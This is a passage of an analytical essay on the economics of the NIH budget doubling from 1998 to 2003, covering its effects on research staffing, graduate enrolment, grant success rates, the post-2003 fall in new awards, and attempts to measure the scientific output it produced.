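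A contribution to Issues in Science and Technology's *Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?* disputes that universities built too much. It argues that the average amount of research space per dollar of funding has fallen, and would have fallen further without the medical schools that opened in the preceding decade, often with money from states that expected a shortage of doctors. On this view, some of the construction had little to do with NIH. But even if the national average fell, particular universities could have been in serious trouble because they borrowed to build and then failed to win the grants they had counted on. The average also doesn't show whether the space was ready when researchers needed it. For example, a laboratory that opened in 2006 would have been too late to help spend the 2001 budget.

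### Postdocs and professors

Training a scientist takes even longer than constructing a building. Students who began a doctorate in 1998 typically finished it after the doubling had ended, and most still had years as postdocs ahead of them. Laboratories that wanted to grow during those five years had to hire people who already had doctorates.

Freeman and Van Reenen attribute much of the increase in postdocs during the doubling to people born outside the United States, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates abroad. Agres reports in *Best and worst of times for biomedical scientists* that neither the number of new American doctorates nor the share of new graduates taking postdoctoral posts rose to match the budget. By 1998, laboratories could recruit worldwide, but when the United States expanded federal research after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in the late 1950s, it relied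 mainly on its own scientists. Salaries rose steeply then, and the higher pay attracted more American students.

Between the start and end of the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18 percent and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences by 13 percent. Setting these against the 66 percent rise in BRDPI-adjusted spending gives the implied elasticities of headcount to real dollars:

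postdocs: ln 1.18 ÷ ln 1.66 = 0.33

senior faculty: ln 1.13 ÷ ln 1.66 = 0.24

A 10 percent larger real NIH budget was associated with about 3 percent more postdocs and a little over 2 percent more senior faculty. Both figures compare one total with another, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of NIH money and could be too high or too low.

These elasticities could be too low because NIH does not pay for all of these people. If NIH had supported half the postdocs in 1998 and the number of other postdocs had not changed, an 18 percent rise in the total would mean a 36 percent rise among those on NIH money, and an elasticity of 0.61 for that group. Companies were another especially large source of jobs. In *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, Levitt (2010) calculates that the research budgets of drug, biotechnology and medical device companies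 grew by $39.9 billion between 1994 and 2008, more than twice the $17.5 billion increase at NIH. He followed 417 scientists who had won competitive NIH postdoctoral fellowships in 1992 to 1994. By 2009, about 30 percent of them worked in industry and 27 percent had tenured posts at research universities.

The elasticities could also be too high, because both groups were already growing. The number of postdocs had been rising quickly since the early 1980s. If it would have grown by 2 percent a year without the doubling, and the budget would have kept growing at its earlier pace of 3.4 percent a year after consumer inflation, then the surge accounts for 7 percent more postdocs and 49 percent more money, and the elasticity is about 0.17. But earlier NIH growth had caused some of the earlier growth in postdocs, so removing all of it probably goes too far. Freeman and Van Reenen note that the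 numbers of postdocs and senior faculty almost stopped growing after the budget levelled off, which suggests that both depended on NIH money.

The number of postdocs can rise without more people entering the field if those already in it stay longer. Hur and colleagues found that US citizens spent more time as postdocs after the doubling, but Agres reports that appointments for American biomedical scientists had been getting shorter. Surveys can easily disagree on this if they reach people at different points in their careers. If Hur and colleagues are right, part of the 18 percent increase came from postdocs who would otherwise have moved to another job, perhaps outside research.

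### The money that did not become postdocs or professors

Higher pay is an unlikely explanation for the slow growth in headcount. Under Romer's rule from the previous section, a headcount elasticity of 0.33 means that two-thirds of the growth in spending went into pay. Pay would then have risen by about 40 percent more than general prices. Neither the BRDPI nor salary surveys show such a rise. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) puts the average salary in biomedical research occupations between 1999 and 2010 at about $75,000 in 2010 prices, with a standard deviation from year to year of about $4,000, or 5 percent. That average covers jobs from technicians to research managers, so it could hide a larger rise for one group, but it is unlikely to hide a general rise of 40 percent.

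Most of the money must therefore have gone to other inputs, or to people outside the two groups. NIH spending per postdoc, adjusted by the BRDPI, rose by 41 percent. The method that separates the number of grants from their size can also divide the whole doubling into parts.

| Part of the increase in NIH spending | Growth | Share of the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| General inflation | 13% | 18% |
| Additional inflation in research prices | 6% | 9% |
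| More real spending per postdoc | 41% | 50% |
| More postdocs | 18% | 24% |

(The shares are logarithmic, and rounding brings their sum slightly above 100.) About a quarter of the doubling corresponded to growth in the number of postdocs, and half to higher real spending per postdoc. This is only an accounting exercise, since NIH doesn't pay for every postdoc and spent most of its budget on other things, but it shows how much of the increase a count of postdocs misses.

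Some of the remainder paid for graduate students. Blume-Kohout and Clack cite earlier work which found that paid research posts for graduate students grew roughly in proportion to universities' life-science research funding, an elasticity near 1, compared with 0.33 for postdocs. Universities could admit more students from the large number of people who graduate in biology each year, while new postdocs already needed a doctorate. Counting these students would raise the growth in researcher-years, though many were beginners whom postdocs and professors had to teach.

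Some of the rest went to technicians, research scientists without faculty posts, clinical trials, equipment, and salaries that universities had previously paid. The available figures do not show how much went to each, which matters for the second link in the chain, from real inputs to effective researchers. If the money bought better instruments, each researcher could do more, and the low headcount elasticities make the doubling look worse than it was. Those elasticities are more accurate if the money mostly replaced universities' own spending.

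### Who got to run a laboratory

Freeman and Van Reenen say the number of principal investigators barely changed while the number of postdocs multiplied. But Lauer's records show that the number of investigators on NIH project grants increased during the doubling, and the 13 percent rise in senior faculty also suggests some growth. Growth in medical schools had started earlier, and Levitt reports that their number of faculty members with PhDs rose by 48 percent between 1993 and 2004. So the number of independent scientists probably rose modestly, by less than the number of grants.

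The doubling did little to help younger scientists become independent. The average age at which scientists received their first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The share of R01s going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22 percent in 1980 to 3 percent in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen do not blame the doubling for this trend, which began decades earlier as laboratories came to depend on experienced people working under a senior scientist. But NIH had an unusual opportunity to reverse it, since it had billions of dollars in new money and did not need to take grants away from anyone. It largely kept its existing way of choosing whom to fund.

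Freeman and Van Reenen think this was a missed investment. A project produces findings anyone can use, and it also teaches the investigator things that help with later projects. A scientist of 35 has perhaps thirty years to use that knowledge and a scientist of 60 has far fewer, so if their proposals are equally good, the grant to the younger one should do more for research in the long run. The argument is weaker in fields that change quickly, where knowledge goes out of date well before a long career ends. It is also weaker if older investigators pass on what they learn to more students.

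### How students responded

The long-run effect of a surge depends partly on whether it brings more students into the field, as the doubling did. Hur and colleagues report that admissions to biomedical doctoral programmes rose by 23 percent in five years. To learn what the students were responding to, Blume-Kohout and Clack compared the cobweb model, in which students go by current pay and jobs, with a rational-expectations model, in which students forecast the market they will face when they graduate and allow for the others who will graduate with them.

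Blume-Kohout and Clack measured enrolment as the number of new full-time graduate students in biomedical sciences divided by the number of bachelor's degrees in biology and chemistry awarded the previous spring, which corrects for years when more students finished college. They compared pay in biomedical research with pay in the jobs that biology and chemistry graduates take without a doctorate. They tested whether enrolment tracked this relative pay in the same year or six years later, when a typical student would be finishing.

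Pay and enrolment can also affect each other, since a large group of graduates drives pay down. To isolate the effect of pay on enrolment, Blume-Kohout and Clack used changes in drug and biotechnology companies' research spending three and four years earlier, which should affect students only by changing the pay and jobs on offer. NIH spending would not work for this because it funds students directly, so more of it would raise enrolment even if scientists' pay stayed the same.

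A 1 percent rise in current relative pay was associated with about 3.4 percent more enrolment, and a 1 percent rise in the number of biomedical research jobs with about 0.9 percent more. Pay and jobs six years ahead had no detectable effect on enrolment. This fits the cobweb model and means that students who enrolled while the NIH budget was rising did not, on average, allow for the possibility that the increases would stop.

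NIH support for students independently raised enrolment. When the number of students on NIH money rose by 1 percent, new enrolment rose by 0.85 percent, or about one additional student for each additional place that NIH paid for. Universities do not seem to have simply used the money to support students they would have admitted anyway. The result supports Romer's view that research grants themselves add to the supply of scientists.

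The extra students who enrolled were, however, less likely to finish on time. A 1 percent rise in the share of entering students with NIH support was associated with nearly 2 percent fewer doctorates six years later, relative to the number who had enrolled. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest that departments may have admitted weaker applicants to fill the extra places, or that some students left with a master's degree when job prospects worsened. Support late in a doctorate also delayed graduation, perhaps because professors wanted to keep experienced laboratory members who cost them little.

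These results rest on only eight years of data for enrolment and five for completion. In the version that includes both pay and NIH support, companies' past research spending predicts pay only weakly, which makes the estimated effect of pay less reliable. The study covers only the boom and its aftermath, so it can't show whether students forecast any better in calmer times. The finding that students follow current conditions is still more credible than the exact size of the response, because earlier research on engineers reached the same conclusion and estimated a similar response to pay, between 2.5 and 4.5 percent.

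The timing of support also seems to matter. When the share of third- or fourth-year students with NIH money rose, more of them completed their doctorates two to three years later. If that result holds up, NIH could have added trained scientists sooner, and with fewer dropouts, by supporting students already partway through their training.

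## 2003 to 2009: the hard landing and the case for slower growth

Congress passed the last instalment of the doubling in February 2003, almost five months after the fiscal year began. It gave NIH $27.16 billion, 16.2 percent more than the year before (Agres 2003, *Final 2003 funding*). By then President Bush had already asked Congress for an increase of about 2 percent for 2004 (Agres 2003, *Funding 2004*).

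Congress was slightly more generous. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, the budget grew by 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, fell by 0.1 percent in 2006 and did not change in 2007. Research prices kept rising, so the budget lost 10.9 percent of its purchasing power through 2007, as measured by the BRDPI. Measured by the CPI, it lost 6.6 percent between 2004 and 2007, and a 2008 forecast put it 13.4 percent below its 2004 level by 2009.

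The reasons for the slowdown had little to do with medical research. Before Bush published his 2004 request, California Healthline's *Bush Expected To Request Lower Funding Increases for NIH* (2003) attributed the expected slowdown to the federal deficit. In the slides of *NIH at the Crossroads*, Elias Zerhouni, then director of NIH, described a "perfect storm" of deficits, defence, Hurricane Katrina, pandemic flu, a new interest in the physical sciences and the after-effects of the doubling itself. In his *Fiscal Year 2007 Budget Request* (2007), he asked the House for $28.4 billion, the same as in 2006.

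Freeman and Van Reenen write that the fall undid much of the doubling, but their own figures suggest a smaller loss. The BRDPI-adjusted budget had risen by 66 percent, and after falling 10.9 percent from that higher level it was still 48 percent above 1998. The claim is fairer when the budget is compared with steady growth. At the earlier pace of 3.4 percent a year after consumer inflation, the budget would have been 44 percent above its 1998 level by 2009, and the forecast put the actual budget only about 52 percent above it. In the meantime, though, NIH had received more than steady growth would have provided. If the budget moved smoothly between these points, the extra money came to about three and a half times the whole 1998 budget.

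Once the NIH budget stopped growing, it fell 11 percent in real terms over several years. The hard landing, meaning the fall in new grants, success rates and job prospects, was worse than that figure suggests because most of the shortfall came out of new awards.

### Why a flat budget cuts new awards

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, model an agency whose grants all last four years and cost the same each year. This is close to NIH practice, since NIH budget tables put the average length of an award at 3.8 to 3.9 years. If B(y) is the budget in year y and F(y) is the money available for new grants, then

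F(y) = B(y) − [F(y−1) + F(y−2) + F(y−3)]

The previous year's budget paid for the same three groups of grants and for one older group, which has now ended. Subtracting one year's budget from the next therefore gives

F(y) = F(y−4) + [B(y) − B(y−1)]

New awards equal those made four years earlier plus the budget increase. When the budget stops growing, new awards fall back to their level of four years earlier.

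The imaginary agency from the earlier sections shows the effect. Here it starts with a budget of 100, of which 25 goes to new awards. The budget grows by 15 percent a year for five years and then stays flat.

| Year | Budget | New awards four years earlier | Increase in budget | New awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
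| 4 | 175 | 25 | 23 | 48 |
| 5 | 201 | 40 | 26 | 66 |
| 6 | 201 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 7 | 201 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 8 | 201 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 9 | 201 | 66 | 0 | 66 |

Spending on new awards falls by 36 percent in year 6, without any cut to the budget. If each grant also costs 4 percent more than the year before, the number of new awards falls by 39 percent. The agency still spends 69 percent more on new awards than it did before the boom, but the drop causes trouble because people had planned around the 66 it spent on them in year 5.

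Larson and colleagues modeled three ways of doubling a $10 billion budget in five years. Equal steps of $2 billion raise new-grant money by 80 percent in the first year and reduce it by 31 percent in the year after the growth ends. Equal percentage steps give a rise of 59 percent and a fall of 36 percent. A hand-adjusted path with smaller steps at the start gives a rise of 40 percent and a fall of 25 percent. They also found that if the budget rises from $10 billion to $12.5 billion for a single year, new-grant money doubles to $5 billion and is zero the year after. It then returns to normal for two years, and the cycle repeats every four years.

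NIH's slowdown was gentler than any of these. Larson and colleagues report that its new-grant money rose by 31 percent in 1999 and by 16, 4, 5 and 10 percent in the next four years. It then rose by 2 percent in 2004 and fell by 5 percent in 2005. They do not fit their model to these figures, and it exaggerates how abruptly growth stopped. NIH spending on research project grants grew by only 10 percent in 2003, and the NIH budget grew a little in the next two years.

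The formula comes much closer to what happened when it is applied to NIH's own spending. NIH spent $7.7 billion on research project grants in 1998, and $8.6, $10, $11.3, $12.6 and $13.8 billion over the next five years. If NIH was in a steady state in 1998 and this spending followed the total budget after 2003, the formula gives falls of 7, 5 and 9 percent in 2004, 2005 and 2006, or 20 percent altogether. The number of R01s and equivalent grants that NIH awarded fell by 19 percent over those three years, from 7,450 to 6,061. The close match is partly luck, because the formula predicts dollars and NIH could change the size of its grants. But it suggests that the end of growth can explain most of the fall in awards.

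Many scientists blamed NIH's priorities instead. A 2006 newsletter from the NIH director lists what they blamed, including clinical trials and the Roadmap, Zerhouni's programme of collaborative research. Zerhouni (2006) points out in *NIH in the Post-Doubling Era* that the Roadmap took only 1.2 percent of the budget. That share understates the Roadmap's possible effect on new awards, which normally make up only about a quarter of grant spending. If all the Roadmap's money had come from new awards, it would have reduced them by nearly 5 percent. This is still only a quarter of the actual fall, and some of the money went back to scientists as Roadmap grants.

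The total number of research grants that NIH was paying hardly changed, from 46,081 in 2003 to between about 46,800 and 47,500 in each of the next four years. A laboratory in the second year of an R01 might have noticed little, while one whose grant was about to end faced much stiffer competition. Counting only new awards therefore exaggerates the loss of research in these years, though the total does not show how insecure laboratories had become.

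NIH could free money for new awards by paying earlier grants less than it had planned. In 2006 it cut payments on continuing grants by 2.35 percent. Since these payments normally take three-quarters of grant spending, the cut would free about 1.8 percent of the total, enough for 7 percent more new awards. NIH used the savings to support new researchers, and first-time awards recovered from 1,384 in 2006 to 1,663 in 2007. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*, grants also became shorter to make room for more grantees. A shorter grant saves nothing in its first year, but it frees money for other grants sooner.

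### Success rates

During the doubling, awards and applications grew at similar rates, so an applicant's chances changed little. After 2003, awards fell while applications kept growing. The figures below, from Freeman and Van Reenen, cover R01s and equivalent grants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 22.7% | 20.5% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 14.7% |
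| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 29.9% | 26.1% | 23.6% |
| Applications, both groups | 20,483 | 24,702 | 27,654 | 28,540 | 29,221 |
| Awards, both groups | 6,327 | 7,450 | 7,035 | 6,489 | 6,061 |

Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate fell by 28 percent for first-time applicants and by 33 percent for scientists who had held grants before. About 55 percent of the combined decline came from NIH making fewer awards, and 45 percent from it receiving more applications. Even if NIH had kept making 7,450 awards a year, the combined rate would have dropped from 30 to 25 percent.

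Applications grew fastest after the doubling ended, rising by 12 percent in 2004 alone. *Research Funding*, an article by officials at three NIH institutes, describes demand taking off in 2003 just as the budget reached a plateau. Applications to those institutes had risen by roughly 60 percent. In *Double research funding?*, the economist Adam Jaffe attributes the growth in applications to the scientists and laboratories added during the doubling. Many of those applications arrived only after the doubling had ended.

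Applicants' chances improved in 2007, when NIH received fewer R01 applications and made more awards. The success rate rose from 16.3 to 19.2 percent for new R01 projects and from 35.0 to 37.5 percent for continuations. The recovery did not last, and by 2011 the success rate across all research project grants was 18 percent, down from 31 percent in 1998, according to *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2012).

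Young scientists were especially exposed. About three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs in the 1970s, whereas Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that at most 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s could expect posts in academic research. Much of that decline came before the doubling, which added more postdocs to compete for academic jobs. NIH's own laboratories also lost 9 percent of their principal investigators.

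### Why fewer awards brought more proposals

One might expect scientists to apply less when their chances get worse. Freeman and Van Reenen built a small model to explain why many do the opposite. A scientist wants a single grant worth V. Writing a proposal costs her c, and each proposal succeeds with probability p. The expected gain from one proposal is

pV − c

and from two it is

[1 − (1 − p)²]V − 2c

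The second proposal helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens with probability p(1 − p). It is therefore worth writing when

p(1 − p)V > c

The left side is small when p is close to 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. Scientists who are nearly certain to win write one proposal, those with little chance write none, and those in between mostly write two.

Suppose the effort of writing a proposal equals a tenth of the value of a grant, so that a scientist writes one only if it raises her chance of winning a grant by more than 10 percentage points. A leading scientist whose proposals each have a 90 percent chance writes only one, because a second would add just 9 points. When NIH makes fewer awards and the chance per proposal drops to 70 percent, a second adds 21 points, so she writes two. Her chance of winning at least one grant is then 91 percent, about the same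 as before. A weaker scientist whose chance falls from 15 to 8 percent stops applying.

Whether total applications rise depends on how many scientists there are of each kind. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that the result depends on the form of the model, and they choose assumptions they think fit the years after the doubling. If applications do rise, the extra effort is wasted from the public's point of view, because NIH has the same number of grants to give.

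Winning a grant took more attempts after 2003. Scientists who won an R01 for a new project had submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. For continuations, the average rose from 1.5 to 1.9 over the same period. The success rate for a new project on its first submission fell from 17.0 percent in 2003 to 7.9 percent in 2006. Most winners had to revise their proposals in response to reviewers and resubmit them, which could delay a project by about a year.

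However, about four-fifths of the growth in applications between 2003 and 2006 came from more people applying. The number of applicants per year rose by 15 percent, from 20,027 to 22,946, while applications per person rose by only 3 percent, from 1.23 to 1.27. Some of the additional applicants were new to the field. Others may have been scientists who used to apply every third year and now applied every second year, which would fit the model even though it wouldn't raise the number of proposals per person in any one year.

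The National Science Foundation (NSF), which had made its awards larger to reduce the time spent on proposals, had a similar experience without a comparable boom. The number of proposals grew by 58 percent between 1997 and 2006, and the share it funded fell from 30 to 21 percent. Winners had submitted an average of 2.2 proposals, up from 1.7, and the share who had submitted three or more rose from 18 to 26 percent. Larger awards made applying more attractive, as the model predicts. NSF's figures also suggest that applications to NIH would have grown somewhat without the doubling.

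The amount of research this displaced is harder to estimate. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz 2012), a master's thesis with the same title as the later paper, cites an infectious-disease researcher who recalled once spending 30 percent of his time on applications and 60 percent by 2007. He was testifying to the Senate about the harm from tight budgets, so he was probably not typical. A rough calculation gives a much smaller average increase. If a proposal takes two months to write (an invented figure), the 4,519 more applications in 2006 than in 2003 took about 750 researcher-years, or a little over 3 percent of the applicants' working time. This estimate leaves out applications for other types of grant, the extra care that goes into a proposal when competition is fierce, and reviewers' time.

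Competition may also have changed what scientists proposed. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that researchers choose safer topics when they fear losing their laboratories. Bourne (2013), in *The writing on the wall*, agrees and adds that reviewers can't reliably tell a proposal in the top 10 percent from one in the top 20. If he is right, a low success rate makes funding more of a lottery without improving the average quality of the work. Both effects are plausible, but neither Bourne nor Freeman and Van Reenen measure how much research is lost as a result.

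### The case for growing slowly

Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that governments should expand research gradually. They start from the equation introduced earlier, in which this year's scientists are the newcomers plus those who stay from the year before. They argue that the country needs a larger stock of research that it can sustain, and that doubling the annual flow of money is only a means to that end.

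The equation explains why a field can reach its target size and still have a jobs crisis. Suppose a field of 100,000 scientists loses 3 percent a year and wants to grow to 120,000. To add 4,000 a year for five years while replacing those who leave, it must recruit 7,000 people in the first year and 7,480 in the fifth. Once it reaches 120,000, it needs only 3,600 newcomers a year, less than half as many as in the fifth year. If it grows over ten years instead, recruitment peaks at 5,540 and then falls by 35 percent. Economists use the same reasoning, called the accelerator model, to explain why companies' investment fluctuates more than their sales.

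The other part of the argument is adjustment cost, meaning what is lost in changing the size of the research system. It includes disruption in laboratories, recruitment and training. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that it rises faster than the size of the change, so that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. The usual formula is quadratic:

adjustment cost = c × (change in size)²

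Adding 100 units of research capacity in one year then costs 10,000c, while adding 20 units a year for five years costs 5 × 400c, or 2,000c, a fifth as much.

The ratio of five comes from the square in the formula. If cost rises with the power 1.5, the sudden expansion costs 2.2 times as much, and if it rises in proportion to the change, both plans cost the same. Freeman and Van Reenen cite research on companies finding that adjustment costs are larger for research than for other kinds of investment, but the size of these costs alone doesn't show how steeply they rise with speed. The choice in 1998 was between five years and ten, and with quadratic costs, taking ten years would have halved the adjustment cost.

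As the previous section showed, the doubling seems to have raised research prices by little more than 1 percent, which is less than theory might suggest. If rapid growth was very inefficient, the losses must have come mainly from disruption, hasty choices, and people who trained for posts that did not exist.

In an endnote, Freeman and Van Reenen say their advice would be wrong if adjustment were mostly a fixed cost, which an institution pays once however large the change. It would then be best to make the change in one jump. They doubt this describes a whole research system, but it might describe a single university, which has to plan a new building and move its laboratories only once.

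### The cost of waiting

Slow growth also means less research in the meantime. In the example above, the gradual plan has 80 units less capacity than the sudden one in the first year, then 60, 40 and 20 less. It gives up 200 unit-years of research and saves 8,000c in adjustment costs. If a unit of capacity produces research worth b a year, the gradual plan is better only when

200b < 8,000c, or b < 40c

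Adding each new unit at the gradual pace costs 20c. Faster growth is therefore worth the extra cost if 20c is less than what a unit produces in six months.

The answer therefore depends on how urgently the results are needed. A treatment that arrives five years late doesn't help patients who die in the meantime, and early discoveries can also make later research more productive. Freeman and Van Reenen's model leaves out this effect on later research. They reply that the benefit must eventually diminish, so rising adjustment costs outweigh it at the margin. That is true of a fast enough expansion, but it doesn't show whether five years was too fast. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument published in Issues in Science and Technology, they accept that sharp increases are sometimes preferable and say it is difficult to determine whether a slower doubling would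 have produced more science.

Gomez Diaz and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what would have happened without the doubling. Their model follows young and established researchers, the grants they apply for, the hours they spend writing applications, and political support for NIH. They adjusted it to match trends since 1970. Without the doubling, the simulated budget grows by about 8 percent a year and overtakes the actual one shortly after 2009. There are fewer researchers and they have less money, but they spend less time on applications, so total hours of research are about the same.

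If that were right, the doubling would have bought almost no additional research time. But the result depends heavily on how the model turns competition into hours of writing, and the model does not reproduce the timing or steepness of the actual fall in success rates. In the model, the doubling also uses up political support, which causes the flat budgets that follow, but deficits and Hurricane Katrina might have stopped the growth anyway. The model counts only hours, so it ignores better equipment and anything else that makes an hour of research more productive.

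### Whether growth would have stopped anyway

The new-award formula offers another way to judge how much damage the speed of the doubling did. If a budget has been growing steadily at a rate g and then stops, new awards fall in the next year by

1 − 1/(1 + g)³

Bourne argues that biomedical research had come to depend on expansion long before 1998. The NIH budget had by then been growing by about 9 percent a year since 1970. A sudden stop after 9 percent annual growth reduces new awards by 23 percent, compared with 36 percent in the example of the doubling. So more than half of the fall in that example would have happened without the surge.

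If the doubling had been spread over ten years, with growth of 7.2 percent a year from the same starting point, new awards would still have fallen by 22 percent in the eleventh year. The size of each year's increase matters as much as the number of years. If Congress had doubled the budget in four equal annual steps, one for each year a grant lasts, new awards would have doubled in the first year and then stayed level. Larson and colleagues found a five-year path that avoids the fall with a less abrupt start. The budget rises from $10 billion to $11 billion, $13.5 billion, $16 billion, $18.5 billion and finally $20 billion, and new-grant money never rises by more than 42 percent in a year.

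These paths steady the supply of new grants, but they don't stop universities from hiring too many people. They also require Congress to commit years in advance, which it rarely does. In 1997 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to endorse doubling the NIH budget in five years. By 2006, members were weighing NIH against other uses of the money. Government Executive's *National Institutes of Health feels budget squeeze* (2006) reports that Representative Dave Weldon, whose district had a large NASA facility, said biomedical research had grown much faster than the physical sciences or NASA. Ralph Regula, the chairman of the subcommittee responsible for NIH, said he would try for more than a flat budget but warned that money was tight.

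Supporters of NIH could reasonably have thought in 1998 that they should take the money while Congress was offering it. If the doubling had been spread over ten years, the budget would have reached about $19 billion by 2003. If growth had then stopped, as it did, NIH would have had nearly $8 billion a year less than it got. A slower plan would have been better for science only if Congress had kept to it through war and deficits. But Congress might have been less likely to restrain a budget that had grown more slowly.

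### Reserves for the end of a boom

Since Congress sets budgets one year at a time, Freeman and Van Reenen suggest ways to smooth out the changes after it appropriates the money. One is to add a "stabilization" payment to each grant, which the university would have to put into a fund and use to support researchers when NIH spending levels off. Alternatively, the government could divert part of the tax credits for company research into a fund for basic research. They concede that current evidence makes it hard to predict how well either would work.

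The imaginary agency could have prevented the drop in new awards by keeping a small reserve. In year 5 it could have spent 50 on new awards instead of 66 and saved the other 16, or 8 percent of that year's budget. New awards could then have stayed at 50 every year, because the agency would have had fewer instalments to pay later. NIH could not do this, because it has to commit nearly all its money in the year it receives it. Payments to university funds would get around that rule.

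Replacing the purchasing power that NIH lost after 2003 would have taken much more. If purchasing power fell evenly by 10.9 percent over the four years to 2007, the total shortfall was about 27 percent of one year's budget. A 3 percent stabilisation payment on all spending during the doubling would have accumulated about 12 percent of a year's budget, less than half the shortfall. Such a fund could keep a good laboratory open between grants for a year or two, but could not support a permanently larger workforce on a shrinking real budget.

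Larson and colleagues propose changing the length of grants instead, which would not require NIH to save anything. In their model, if NIH had started awarding a mix of three-, four- and five-year grants in 1999, with budget increases of $2 billion a year, the largest fall in money for new grants would have been 2 percent instead of 31 percent. To prevent the initial jump as well, NIH would have had to start in 1995, when Congress was still debating whether to cut NIH's budget.

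In the simulation by Gomez Diaz and colleagues, saving part of the new money in a reserve worked better than limiting the number of students. Halving the share of students that each grant supported during the doubling raised success rates a little but reduced the total amount of research. When NIH kept a reserve and let the number of grants grow steadily, success rates held up after 2003 and research hours kept rising. They note that a reserve would require changing the rules on annual spending, which would face political obstacles. A Congress looking for savings might also see a large reserve as a reason to appropriate less.

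## 2007 to 2025: measuring what the doubling produced

Congress doubled the NIH budget in the hope of medical discoveries, which counts of grants and postdocs don't measure. Researchers have tried to measure what NIH funding produced using papers, citations, patents and new drugs. Their findings range from no visible effect to a contribution to half of recent drugs, largely because the researchers asked different questions and studied different periods.

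### Counts of American papers

In 2007, when scientists were complaining about the flat budget, the biophysicist Sachs reasoned in *Is the NIH budget saturated?* that they would lobby better if they could show that earlier increases had raised output. He searched a journal index for papers with the keyword "biology" and compared the United States with the rest of the world, where research budgets had not doubled. The number of American papers increased, but so did the number from elsewhere, and he saw no upward jump. Searches for "neuron", "RNA", "DNA" and "disease" gave similar results.

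His figures for "neuron" allow a rough elasticity. American papers with this keyword grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6 percent a year from 1999 to 2005. By 2005, American laboratories were therefore publishing about 4 percent more of them than they would have at the earlier pace. The NIH budget in 2003, after consumer inflation, was about 49 percent larger than its own earlier pace would have made it. Allowing two years between spending and publication,

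ln 1.04 ÷ ln 1.49 = 0.10

A 10 percent larger budget would then have produced about 1 percent more papers.

The number of papers may be a poor measure of research here, because journals limit how many appear. The index grew from 4,500 journals to 6,500 between 1994 and 2006, about 3 percent a year, which is close to the growth rate of American papers on neurons. Sachs himself thought the rise in papers had more to do with publishers than with scientists. If he was right, extra research would have led to better papers or fiercer competition for space, neither of which he could measure by counting papers.

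An NIH institute director suggested to Sachs that the results were only delayed. Sachs replied that the delay would have to exceed ten years, which made little sense for grants lasting three to five years. But the first large increase came in fiscal 1999 and his growth rates stop in 2005, which is too early to rule out a delay of more than six years. He also thought it a bad sign that the number of papers didn't fall once the budget stopped growing, but there was little reason to expect a fall, because NIH was still paying for as many grants as before.

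Freeman and Van Reenen compared fields within the United States and found that biology and medicine's share of American science and engineering articles did not rise between 1995 and 2005, even though these fields were getting a larger share of the country's basic research money. According to Hur and colleagues, the NIH budget rose from the equivalent of 54 percent of all other federal research spending in 1995–98 to 92 percent in 2003, a relative increase of 70 percent.

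This comparison can rule out a large effect but would probably miss a small one. Suppose biology and medicine had produced half of all American papers in 1995. If papers had grown in proportion to money, the two fields' share would have reached 63 percent. With an elasticity of 0.2, it would have reached only 52.7 percent, and changes in which journals an index covers could easily hide a difference that small.

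### Scientists on either side of the funding line

National totals lack a good comparison group. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) uses a better one, drawn from NIH's records of every R01 application from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. NIH funds applications roughly in order of their review scores until the money runs out. A scientist just above the funding line should be about as good as one just below it, so any later difference in their output probably comes from the grant.

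Institutes sometimes fund applications out of order, so a few scientists below the line win and a few above it lose. Economists correct for this by dividing one difference by another:

effect of a grant = difference in papers across the line ÷ difference in the share funded across the line

For example, suppose 80 percent of scientists just above the line get a grant and 20 percent of those just below it do. If the higher group publishes an average of 0.6 more papers each, a grant adds 0.6 divided by the 0.6 difference in funding rates, or one paper.

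Jacob and Lefgren found that an R01 grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Unsuccessful applicants therefore published about 14 papers in the same period. In an earlier version of the study, Jacob and Lefgren found that NIH postdoctoral fellowships also added about one paper, a gain of 20 percent because postdocs publish less.

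At face value, the result implies that a paper is very expensive. Győrffy, Herman and Szabó (2020) contrast it with a study of universities in which an extra $1 million of federal research funding was associated with ten more articles, or $100,000 each. Jacob and Lefgren suggest the explanation is that scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere.

Suppose Ann wins a $1.7 million R01, and Ben, whose application was just as good, narrowly misses one and gets $1.4 million from a foundation. Comparing the two shows what an extra $300,000 buys. But Ben's $1.4 million would otherwise have gone to Carla, who now closes her project. Without the R01, Ann would have competed for the foundation's money too. So the full effect of NIH's $1.7 million includes research by people like Carla, who don't appear in the comparison. One scientist can replace a lost grant with another funder's money,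 but other funders could not replace the whole NIH budget if Congress removed it.

For the same reason, no one can turn the 7 percent into an elasticity without knowing how much money the losers found. If winners ended up with 50 percent more research money than losers, the elasticity is ln 1.07 ÷ ln 1.5, or 0.17. If they ended up with only 10 percent more, it is 0.71.

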